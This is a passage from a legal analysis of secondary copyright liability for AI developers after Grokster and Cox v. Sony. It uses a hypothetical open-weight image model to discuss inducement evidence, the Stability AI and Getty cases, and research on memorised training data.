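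The third kind of evidence was how the companies made money. They showed advertisements to people using the programs, so they earned more as use grew, and most of the use was infringing. Souter said this evidence would not have been enough by itself either.

Under footnote 12, the studio cannot win an inducement claim just by showing that Larkfield left the fox in the training data or shipped Heron without a filter. But if the studio also finds an email in which Larkfield's marketing director hopes to attract people who want free cartoon characters, the missing filter becomes further evidence against the company. Skipping a precaution is therefore legally riskier for a developer whose staff have written carelessly about what the model is for.

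The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court, which, as Seltzer notes, found that StreamCast had induced infringement.

### Ten per cent against nine

Six of the nine justices went on to debate usage share in two separate opinions, with three justices on each side. The other three joined neither opinion.

Justice Stephen Breyer thought Grokster's program passed the Betamax test. Stevens, who had written the Betamax opinion, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with him. The studios' own expert had classified 75% of the files as infringing and 15% as likely infringing, which left about 10%. In the Betamax case, about 9% of recordings were of sports, religious and educational programmes whose owners did not object to taping. Breyer read the earlier opinion as treating that share as substantial by itself, so he thought 10% was enough too.

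Justice Breyer thought that 10% lawful use might well be too low if the figure could never rise, but he expected lawful file-sharing to grow. He read "capable" as referring to lawful uses that are plausible, not merely theoretical. The Sony rule would therefore not protect descramblers, even if someone could imagine a lawful use for one.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to decide the point without a trial. The expert had too little information to say what the remaining 10% of files were, so he had not found them to be lawful. The companies relied mostly on anecdotes, some of them second-hand. One film archivist had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through programs like Grokster, but he later testified that he did not know whether any Grokster user had done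 so. Ginsburg added that even a large number of lawful files might not be substantial if infringing files greatly outnumbered them. For example, 100 million lawful files would be only 10% of a network of a billion.

Ginsburg was right to distrust the comparison, for more reasons than she gave. The 9% in the Betamax case was a share of the recordings people made, while the 10% was a share of the files available. Souter pointed out that the evidence showed little about which files people downloaded. The 9% also excluded unauthorized time-shifting, which the Court separately held to be fair use. Time-shifting was the main use of the Betamax, so the lawful share of taping was probably far higher than 9%.

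It would be even harder to calculate such a figure for Heron. A statistician can sample the files already on a network, but Heron generates pictures in response to prompts, so a sample of its output depends on the prompts the tester chooses. The studio's expert could request a thousand cartoon foxes and report that nearly all of them infringed, while Larkfield's expert could request a thousand illustrations of church fêtes and report that none did. An expert could instead count the adapters posted on hosting sites and work out how many are for drawing protected characters. But that count, like the 90% in *Grokster*, would show what is available, not how often people use it.

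Breyer's practical argument for a lenient rule is more persuasive than his arithmetic. A developer needs to know before release whether it will be liable, because damages can be enormous. He noted that statutory damages ranged from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. If users infringed 10,000 works, damages would total between $7.5 million and $300 million. He also doubted that judges could settle technical disputes about safer designs, which is an objection to Posner's cost requirement and to any test based on a reasonable alternative design. In one such dispute, the studios said it would be easy to filter out infringing files, Grokster said it would not, and several apparently disinterested computer scientists sided with Grokster.

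### Evidence of encouragement in a model release

To prove inducement against Larkfield, a studio would look at everything the company published with Heron and then ask for its internal emails. The artists suing Stability AI over its image models already rely partly on the company's public statements. The table applies the reasoning in *Aimster* and *Grokster* to the main items in a release.

| Item | Would tend to show encouragement | Would not show it alone |
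|---|---|---|
| Model card | Lists drawing studios' characters among the intended uses | Warns that Heron can draw them |
| Name | Imitates the name of a service known for infringement | Has no connection with infringement |
| Sample prompts | Nearly all ask for famous characters | Ask for ordinary subjects |
| Training choices | Larkfield adds a studio's films to attract people who want its characters | Larkfield fails to remove the fox from a broad collection of pictures |
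| Missing safeguards | An advertisement promises the characters that other models refuse to draw | A technical note states that Heron has no filter |
| Replies to users | Staff explain how to make the fox match the film | Staff help with installation and fix faults |

A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and limits. A warning on the card proves that Larkfield knew Heron could infringe, but Souter held that knowledge alone is not enough for liability. This is sensible, because developers would stop publishing warnings if courts treated them as invitations. But if the warning appears beneath a gallery of perfect cartoon foxes, a jury may reasonably decide that Larkfield did not mean it.

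Sample prompts are probably the easiest way for a developer to accidentally create evidence against itself. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples, including songs the record companies had already complained about. Posner called the tutorial the invitation to infringe that had been missing in the Betamax case. The National Law Review's *Copy That* (2026) warns AI companies that tutorials, example prompts and default settings can read like a how-to guide. One prompt featuring a famous character in a set of fifty would be much weaker evidence than a page full of such prompts.

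Training choices are harder to classify because the same choice can have different purposes. Larkfield might label thousands of pictures of the fox so that Heron draws it better, or so that Heron recognises requests for it and refuses them. Internal messages would usually show which purpose Larkfield had. Under footnote 12, merely leaving the fox in the data is not enough to establish inducement. But Anderson reports that courts have taken a fairly broad view of what evidence is relevant to inducement, and have considered decisions to add or omit design features, so a developer's advertising may not be all that matters.

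Advertising a lack of safeguards is the hardest item to assess. Hobbyists often call a model that does not refuse requests "uncensored". StreamCast's advertisements were damaging because they were aimed at Napster's users, who had overwhelmingly been swapping copyrighted music, so an offer to replace Napster was in effect an offer of more infringement. The people who want an uncensored model are more varied, and include novelists writing about murder, nurses with questions about overdoses and security researchers testing their own networks. The word alone should therefore not prove that a developer wanted anyone to break the law. An advertisement would be much closer to StreamCast's if it were aimed at people whom another image service had just stopped from generating film characters.

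Answering users' questions creates a similar problem. Grokster and StreamCast had advised people who emailed for help with playing copyrighted films they had downloaded. Souter counted this as evidence of encouragement, although he said that ordinary technical support and updates would not by themselves create liability. Grokster's founder contended that he often did not read the emails fully before answering. Larkfield would also have to deal with answers from volunteers, who handle many of the questions about open models on public forums. If a volunteer tells Anna how to perfect the fox, a court would have to decide whether he was speaking for Larkfield.

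Anna does not need to have seen any of this material. The record in *Grokster* did not show whether StreamCast had released some of its advertisements, but Souter still used them as evidence of the company's purpose. He also explained that the wrongful act includes both distributing the product and encouraging its misuse. If Larkfield launched Heron with a campaign about free cartoon characters, the studio could use the campaign in a claim over Anna's T-shirts even if she had found Heron through a friend. The studio would still have to prove that she infringed.

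People who modify Heron will also advertise their work. If a hobbyist publishes an adapter and promises that it draws the studio's fox perfectly every time, the promise is strong evidence against the hobbyist. It is evidence of Larkfield's intent only if Larkfield adopts the promise as its own, for instance by recommending the adapter on Heron's download page.

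## Cox v. Sony and the end of liability for knowledge alone

Grokster and StreamCast lost because they had encouraged infringement. But a supplier that encourages no infringement may still learn which customers are infringing and keep serving them. For more than 50 years, federal appeals courts held such a supplier liable if it had materially contributed to the infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

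### The notices and the verdict

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing their songs online and trace them to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had apparently used to infringe copyright.

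Cox sent a subscriber a warning after the second notice. After more notices, it suspended the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and heard a warning from an employee. After 13 notices, it could end the service for good. In those two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and showed more interest in keeping the revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

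A Virginia jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works. It found the infringement wilful and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 a work. An appeals court overturned the vicarious finding because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from infringement. The court upheld the contributory finding, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable in itself. It ordered a new trial on damages.

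### Two ways to prove intent

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that its service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Sony could show neither. It had no evidence that Cox had promoted infringement, and Cox had sent warnings that discouraged it. Internet access also has lawful uses. The appeals court had relied on Cox's knowledge of infringement and its failure to do enough to stop it, but Thomas wrote that these alone do not make a provider liable.

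Sony also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from liability for their users' infringements if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sony argued that Congress would have had little reason to offer that protection if providers faced no liability for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the act creates defences, not liabilities, and that a provider that fails to qualify may still argue that it did nothing unlawful.

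Ochoa finds little reasoning behind the two-part test. Thomas took the second part from Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*. Only three justices supported that opinion, and Ginsburg did not say that its list of grounds for liability was complete. Ochoa also thinks Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Cox, unlike the maker of the Betamax, had a continuing relationship with its customers and could end it.

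That second criticism is good, but it does not apply to open weights, because Larkfield was already in the same position as the Betamax's maker before *Cox*. The ruling did more for companies that host their models, because it extended the protection products already had to continuing services. It also weakens Anderson's worry that staying involved after release increases a developer's legal risk, at least for contributory claims.

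A court would probably apply the test from Cox to model weights, even though weights are downloadable files and Thomas wrote about services throughout. He relied on earlier cases about products, and the appeals court sentence he rejected was about "supplying a product".

### Sotomayor, Taamneh and the gun makers

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, also ruled for Cox but objected to limiting the proof of intent to two methods. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other fault-based rules from the common law, and she would have decided the case under one of them, aiding and abetting.

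She gave the example of a man who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking contributory liability. She added that Cox could now abandon its warnings, and that its own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the 1998 act's protection would no longer have any effect. The majority did not really answer her. The best defence of its rule is that lower courts can apply it easily, which Ochoa counts as one of its few benefits.

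Sotomayor took her account of aiding and abetting from two recent cases, which matter here because neither was about copyright. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs blamed social media companies for an ISIS attack, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, recommended its posts through their algorithms, and did too little to remove them. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires "consciously and culpably" taking part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. It ruled for the companies because they had given ISIS no special treatment and the connection between their services and the attack was too remote.

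Knowledge can still count under this approach, but it must be fairly specific. The law treats someone as intending a result if he acts knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the suit over guns that reached drug cartels, Mexico did not identify any particular criminal sale that the gun makers had assisted. The Court said that a plaintiff who makes such a general accusation must plausibly allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". Mexico could not, partly because the makers had treated lawful and unlawful dealers alike.

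Sotomayor then applied these cases to Cox. Cox could tell from a notice which connection someone had used, but not who had used it. The infringer on a family's connection might be a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold access to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own, and she compared these providers with the distributors between the gun makers and the dealers. She concluded that Sony had shown at most that Cox was indifferent to infringement, which is not enough to make it liable.

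The household example is less convincing than the rest. If Cox was substantially certain that someone in a house would infringe again, it is not obvious why it also needed to know which family member. But the reasoning fits open weights well, because Larkfield doesn't know who its users are, and many of them get Heron from a hosting site or from someone who has modified it.

The disagreement between Thomas and Sotomayor therefore matters more for hosted models. A company that hosts an image generator can see each prompt and the account that sent it. If one customer asks for the studio's fox every day and says he is selling T-shirts, the company might well be liable under Sotomayor's approach, but under the majority's it would be liable for contributory infringement only if it had encouraged him.

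*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* do not settle every claim outside copyright. Both cases were decided under federal statutes, and the Supreme Court does not have the final say on state tort law. A state court hearing the hospital's claim against Larkfield could define aiding and abetting more broadly. But it would have reason to hesitate, because the justices drew on general common-law principles that state judges also use.

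### Contributory claims against AI companies

Before *Cox*, alleging knowledge was often enough for a contributory claim to proceed. In October 2025, a federal judge in California let music publishers pursue Anthropic because they had plausibly alleged that it knew people were using its chatbot to produce song lyrics, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025). After *Cox*, the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims. The law firm McKool Smith, which tracks AI copyright suits, reports that they apparently told Anthropic the night before its main brief was due. They did not directly say why, but the firm thinks *Cox* was the likely reason.

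The *New York Times* also gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it. The *Times* tried to keep a claim against Microsoft by arguing that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own infringement and supplied OpenAI with computing tools tailored to that purpose. This argument replaced its earlier theory that Microsoft was liable for what ChatGPT's users did.

In August 2026, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringements, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. These included the *Times* claim that he had allowed to proceed in April 2025. The litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes his orders in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. He also refused to let the newspapers add their new theories against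 Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. That ruling was about amending a complaint, so another plaintiff could still try the same argument.

The publisher Ziff Davis lost its active contributory claim in the same way. Stein also dismissed without prejudice its claims about some newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5, which had been on hold. Another group of publishers, led by Advance Local Media, dropped its contributory claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most such claims will disappear, and that arguments about tailoring will usually fail because the models can easily produce lawful work.

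The Hollywood studios' case against Midjourney tests what remains of contributory liability after *Cox*. On 21 July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. The studios replied in August that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of intent and that Midjourney had not addressed their vicarious theory, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney responded in part that the studios were relying on the conduct of third parties for whom it was not responsible, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). A ruling on that point would be relevant to Larkfield because third parties modify Heron and advertise the results.

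The judge does not appear to have decided the motion by early December 2026, and the two sides have continued to exchange evidence. At the end of September, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos it used to train five versions of its model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

Some claims have survived *Cox*, at least at the stage where a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two, one of them in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. In that case, authors complained about certain scripts in a toolkit that companies use to build language models. The scripts allegedly did nothing except download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit had many lawful uses, but in May 2026 the judge found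 it plausible that the scripts had none and let the claim continue.

This approach could matter for modified models. A hobbyist might publish a complete copy of Heron, altered to draw the studio's fox, and argue that the whole model can still draft letters. The studio would cite *Nazemian* and ask the court to look only at the alteration. But the alteration is harder to separate from the model than a script is from its toolkit, because it is spread across billions of weights. The studio's argument is stronger against someone who publishes the alteration as a separate adapter file.

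The other surviving case is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer's company alleged that Twitter, now X, did nothing after receiving more than 100 notices about infringing pictures. Six days after the *Cox* ruling, a California judge allowed the claim to proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But Thomas wrote that knowledge and inaction are not enough for liability, and he treated Cox's warnings only as further evidence that Cox had not induced infringement. The case is also a poor guide to open weights, because Twitter hosted the pictures and could have removed them.

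### The response in Congress

Congress could reverse the ruling by amending the Copyright Act. In April 2026, Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, called the Court's treatment of decades of law "shocking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026). In May she told a Senate subcommittee that the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law". Donaldson's *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (2026) reports her suggestion that Congress could either write contributory infringement into the statute or let courts order internet providers to act against infringement without finding them at fault.

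*The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026), a guest article on IPWatchdog, disputes that the ruling left a gap, arguing that it left in place the system through which providers and copyright owners already cooperate.

So far, lawmakers have shown more interest in the second remedy. In September 2026, members of both parties introduced the DEFEND IP Act, which would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites (Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The main AI copyright bills surveyed in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) deal with training data, not with liability for users' infringements. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

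If Congress restored the old standard, the effect on open-weight developers would depend heavily on the wording. The Congressional Research Service suggests that an amendment could define material contribution to an infringement and what the supplier must know. A rule against continuing to serve a known infringer would affect hosted models but have little effect on Larkfield. A rule against supplying a product that the supplier knows some people will misuse would affect nearly every developer that publishes weights, and would come close to overruling the Betamax case.

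### When the developer learns of misuse after release

Suppose that six months after releasing Heron, Larkfield receives 5,000 notices from the studio. Each includes a Heron-generated picture of the fox, and one notice names Anna. Larkfield reads them, does nothing and leaves the download page up.

Under *Cox*, the studio has no contributory claim on these facts. Cox won even though it kept connecting households that it could have disconnected, whereas Larkfield cannot stop Anna. The download page is still available to new users, but that matters little because the notices don't show what the next person will do with Heron.

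Larkfield would face greater legal risk if it knew who was downloading its weights. Some developers require people to register before downloading. If Anna registers under her own name for a new version, Heron 2, Larkfield will be in the position of the provider in Sotomayor's shop example. The majority would still protect Larkfield, but Sotomayor might not. A developer that expects Congress or a later Court to move towards her view therefore has a reason either to check its registrations against the notices it receives or to avoid collecting names.

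Larkfield must also decide how to treat the fox in Heron 2's training data. If it leaves the fox in, it has only failed to prevent infringement, which *Cox* and footnote 12 of *Grokster* both permit. But suppose it has learned from the notices that people like the fox, and it adds more pictures to attract them. Heron 2 would still have plenty of lawful uses, so it would not be tailored to infringement as Thomas defined the term. The studio would have to argue that the extra training itself encouraged infringement. Thomas's remark that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier" gives that argument some support, because it suggests that a deliberate change of that kind might count against a provider. Sotomayor also read the majority as leaving providers liable if they design a service to facilitate infringement.

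The analysis of the same facts changes when the harm is to the hospital. If a security firm tells Larkfield that criminals have used modified copies of Heron against 40 hospitals, Larkfield knows about as much as the gun makers knew about the cartels. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, it does not become an accomplice by continuing to publish Heron. It could become one if Carl told its support staff which hospital he was attacking and they helped him with his program. It would also risk becoming one if it gave criminals special treatment, for example by preparing a version without refusals for a forum where they trade tools.

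But the security firm's report would be valuable evidence in a negligence case. To win, the hospital would have to show that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee, and after 40 attacks it would be hard for Larkfield to argue that it couldn't foresee another. Larkfield could do very little about the copies already in circulation, but a jury could still ask what it changed before releasing Heron 2 and whether it warned hospitals about the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting.

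A developer's lawyers may therefore give different advice about studying misuse, depending on the type of harm. Larkfield can now study how people misuse Heron without its findings making it liable for copyright infringement, which was not true under the *Napster* ruling, but anything it finds about other harms may help a plaintiff show that it should have acted.

### Claims that Cox does not affect

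*Cox* concerns only liability for someone else's infringement, so a developer remains directly liable for its own, including any unlawful copying it did to train the model and possibly the distribution of weights that contain copies of protected works. Direct infringement requires no intent. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that the judge in a case over Eminem's songs let the plaintiffs argue that Meta had itself copied the songs by storing them in its music libraries. The judge dismissed a separate claim of inducement, because after *Cox* inducement is only a way of proving contributory infringement. On that reasoning, the artists who accuse Stability AI of inducement can still use their evidence if they present it as proof of contributory infringement.

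Vicarious liability also survives, because the Court declined to hear Sony's appeal on it. Ochoa expects copyright owners to turn to vicarious claims, and notes that most courts treat the power to cut off a user as sufficient control. A hosted image generator is therefore at risk if customers pay for it because it draws famous characters. Larkfield can't cut off people who download Heron, and they pay it nothing. If Larkfield also sells access to Heron on its own computers, the studio could bring a vicarious claim over infringement by those customers.

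Ochoa thinks sites that host downloads will keep taking down infringing material when copyright owners complain, because doing so protects them from direct and vicarious claims as well as contributory ones. If a hobbyist posts an adapter that contains or reproduces the studio's fox, the studio may get a quicker and more useful result by sending the hosting site a notice than by suing Larkfield.

The studio might also try trademark law, since buyers could think that it had made or approved Anna's T-shirts. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone whom it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa observes that the Court rejected almost the same standard for copyright in *Cox*, and he predicts that defendants will now attack the trademark standard. Even if it survives, it fits open weights poorly, because Larkfield no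 longer supplies Anna with anything once she has Heron.

*Cox* also doesn't cover negligence or product liability, so the hospital and the classmate can still bring those claims. The studio cannot avoid *Cox* by relabeling its copyright claim as negligence, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect the same rights.

Finally, legislators can still impose liability for knowledge alone, or without it. Thomas's main reason for refusing to extend contributory liability was that the Copyright Act does not mention it, and he noted that Congress ordinarily imposes secondary liability expressly. That reasoning does not help a defendant when a statute expressly imposes such liability. Defendants in other fields will cite *Cox* anyway, as Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency software Tornado Cash, has done in his criminal case. How much it helps them will depend on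 the state of mind each statute requires.

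## Stable Diffusion in court and the claim that weights are copies

The Betamax rule and *Cox* limit a supplier's liability for what its customers do. A copyright owner can avoid both by arguing that the supplier itself infringed, because the weights contain the owner's work. The US Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works and distribute copies to the public. Its definition of a copy covers any object that holds a work in a form people can perceive with the help of a machine. If Heron's weights hold the studio's cartoon fox in that sense, Larkfield copied the fox when it trained the model and distributed a copy to everyone who downloaded the weights.

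Heron's lawful uses would then matter much less. A shop that sells a disc with 99 home-made films and one pirated feature can't defend itself by showing that most buyers watch only the home-made films. Direct infringement also requires no intent, so it would not help Larkfield that it never encouraged anyone to draw the fox. Larkfield could still argue fair use, but a judge would weigh Heron's other purposes against the harm to the studio's market instead of treating them as a complete defence.

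The remedies could also be harsher. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs and could order the same for an infringing model. Larkfield could delete its own files but not the copies that other people had downloaded. Those people could be infringing too, because downloading a model means copying it. A hospital that downloaded Heron could infringe the copyright in a cartoon even if it used the model only to summarise patients' records.

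This is close to the control over unrelated trade that Justice Stevens refused to give the studios in the Betamax case. A studio that owns one character could interfere with every use of a model that contains thousands of characters. Yet the theory does not help people whom users harm in other ways, such as Ben's former classmate, whose photographs were not in Heron when Larkfield published it.

### The artists' claims against Stability AI

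Three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, brought the leading American case in January 2023, and seven more joined later. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, the art site DeviantArt and Runway, which the artists say helped to train and distribute Stable Diffusion. The training pictures came from LAION, a set of lists of web addresses for billions of images. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed almost everything except the claim that Stability had copied pictures to train the model. He told the artists that if they thought Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of their work, they had to explain what that meant.

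The artists tried again, and in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) Orrick let the new copyright claims go ahead. Against Runway, the artists argued that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is itself an infringing copy of their pictures, and that distributing the model amounts to distributing the pictures. Orrick observed that both arguments depend on whether the model contains the works in some manner. At that stage, he did not think the claims failed because the model might hold the works only as mathematical representations. He cited a copyright treatise, which explains that a film is still a film whether it is stored on tape or on disc.

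The artists added a claim of inducement against Stability, based on its free distribution of two later versions of Stable Diffusion. They argued first that if the model is an infringing work, everyone who downloads it infringes, and Stability caused this by giving the model away. Second, they alleged that Stability had encouraged people to make infringing pictures. Stability replied that the first accusation was really a claim of direct infringement. On the second, it said that it had done nothing to promote infringement and that the artists did not dispute that Stable Diffusion has substantial lawful uses.

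The artists' best evidence was a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the model packed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those". Orrick let the claim proceed based on this remark and research showing that image models sometimes reproduce their training pictures. He thought the case differed from the Betamax case because the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion uses copies of their work in its normal operation and that Stability built it that way to make infringement easier. Stability says that any reproduction is a glitch. Orrick left that dispute until there was evidence to decide it.

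The claim against Runway also survived, although the artists had no comparable statement from anyone there. Orrick relied on allegations that Runway had helped develop the model, and so knew how it used the training images, and that Runway had offered the model on popular coding websites and in its own products.

### What remains of the inducement claim after Cox

The artists' claim about outputs now looks weak. They have not contested that Stable Diffusion has substantial lawful uses, so under *Cox* they must prove that Stability encouraged infringement. The ruling on Runway is the most vulnerable, because knowing how a model works and making it publicly available, as nearly every open-weight developer does, is not encouragement.

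Mostaque's remark is weaker evidence of intent than it first appears, because he was boasting about what the model could do, whereas StreamCast had advertised to Napster's users. The artists need evidence that Stability wanted people to recreate protected pictures. Such evidence may exist, and the artists have had time since 2024 to obtain Stability's documents. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) notes that copyright owners can still use a product's design, marketing and internal messages to show that its maker encouraged infringement.

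The accusation about downloads could survive *Cox*, but only if the artists prove that the weights are copies. Every download of Stable Diffusion would then infringe unless fair use applied, and Stability plainly intended people to download it. But the artists would hardly need the inducement claim, because they could sue Stability directly for distributing the copies. Stability's objection that they had relabelled a direct claim was therefore fair, although it does not weaken the direct claim.

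So the contents of the weights matter more than Stability's intentions, and Mostaque's boast about those contents cannot be literally true. A two-gigabyte file divided evenly among five billion pictures has less than half a byte for each, which is not enough to store a single letter of text. But a model doesn't have to treat every picture alike, and it could store a few well and the rest hardly at all.

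DeviantArt argued that the model was unlikely to hold the artists' works, citing a study by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. By DeviantArt's account, Carlini selected 350,000 of the pictures that occurred most often in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found near-copies of only 109 among the model's outputs. That is about 0.03%, even though the model was more likely to memorise these pictures than others. DeviantArt also warned that the artists' theory would make the millions of people who had downloaded such models infringers. Orrick declined to decide the case on a disputed reading of one study. That was proper at that stage, but the artists will eventually have to show that their own pictures are in the model.

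According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), Orrick has moved the hearing on whether any claims can be decided without a trial from February 2027 to 29 September 2027. The two sides' opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. He has not set a trial date.

Another judge may apply *Cox* to Stable Diffusion first. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures that it says were in the LAION datasets. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that users generate the outputs, that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", and that the contributory claim fails for lack of intent. The hearing is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

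EVOX is also suing the download site Hugging Face. If weights are copies, a site that offers them is distributing copies, even if it doesn't know what they contain. The site would then have a strong reason to remove a model as soon as a copyright owner complained. A photographer might be able to get a general-purpose model taken off its main download site by sending a letter, long before any court had examined the weights.

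### Measuring what a model has memorised

Researchers can partly measure whether a language model holds a particular book. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages.

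The probability of the whole continuation, *p*, is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

This product shrinks quickly. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the full continuation only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. Even this threshold requires an average of about 87% for each token. A sentence can usually continue in many sensible ways, so a model will almost never assign such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless it has memorised them.

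Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers gave it only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel's opening chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

If someone can recover an entire novel from a model's weights by prompting it with a few opening words, it is hard to argue that the weights do not contain the novel, because the prompt could not have supplied the rest of the text. For that book and that model, the theory that weights are copies seems right, and fair use would be the developer's better argument. The same measurements undermine the broader claim that every model is a copy of everything in its training data, so a court would have to consider each combination of work and model separately.

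That is awkward for the artists, who want to represent everyone with a registered work in the LAION datasets. If Stable Diffusion has memorised one member's picture but not another's, the two members have different cases. Cooper and colleagues expect their results to make class actions harder for this reason. Orrick will decide whether to certify the artists' class after the same September hearing.

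A court must also decide how easy it must be to extract a work before that matters legally. Cooper and colleagues chose their threshold as scientific evidence of memorisation and suggest that copyright might require more, because the practical risk is small if extracting one passage takes thousands of prompts. But they add that in later work they could often recover passages near the threshold almost word for word in a single attempt.

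Publishing the weights weakens a developer's position on this claim in two ways. First, the test uses the model's exact probabilities, which a hosted service can withhold but anyone can calculate from open weights. The studio can therefore examine Heron without asking a judge for access. Second, if the weights are a copy, Larkfield has distributed that copy to the public, while a company that keeps its weights private has not. Cooper and colleagues think this difference matters to fair use. Larkfield's lack of control over how people use Heron helps it against contributory and vicarious claims, but not against this one.

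The fox is a harder case than a novel, because Heron may have learned what the fox looks like from thousands of different pictures without memorising any of them. Copyright protects a distinctive character as well as individual drawings, so the studio could argue that Heron's ability to draw the fox on request proves that the character is in the weights. Larkfield would answer that being able to draw something is different from holding a drawing of it. Larkfield has the better argument, because under the studio's argument nearly every capable image model would be an infringing copy, even one that could not reproduce any picture from its training data. The studio would still have its ordinary claim against Anna for the T-shirts.

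### Getty and the meaning of "infringing copy"

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in London over the same family of models. By the end of the trial, it had dropped its claims about training. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that this was partly because Getty lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was for "secondary infringement", which in UK law covers people who import or deal in infringing copies, knowing or having reason to believe that they are infringing. The term does not refer to liability for users' acts.

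The 1988 copyright act applies to an "article" that is an "infringing copy". An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because training had involved copying its photographs, even if none of the photographs remained in the weights.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, such as a downloaded file, because otherwise people could freely import pirated works electronically. But she held that an infringing copy must contain the work or have contained it at some time, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty won on some of its trade mark claims because certain outputs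 carried its watermarks, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* describes that success as very limited.

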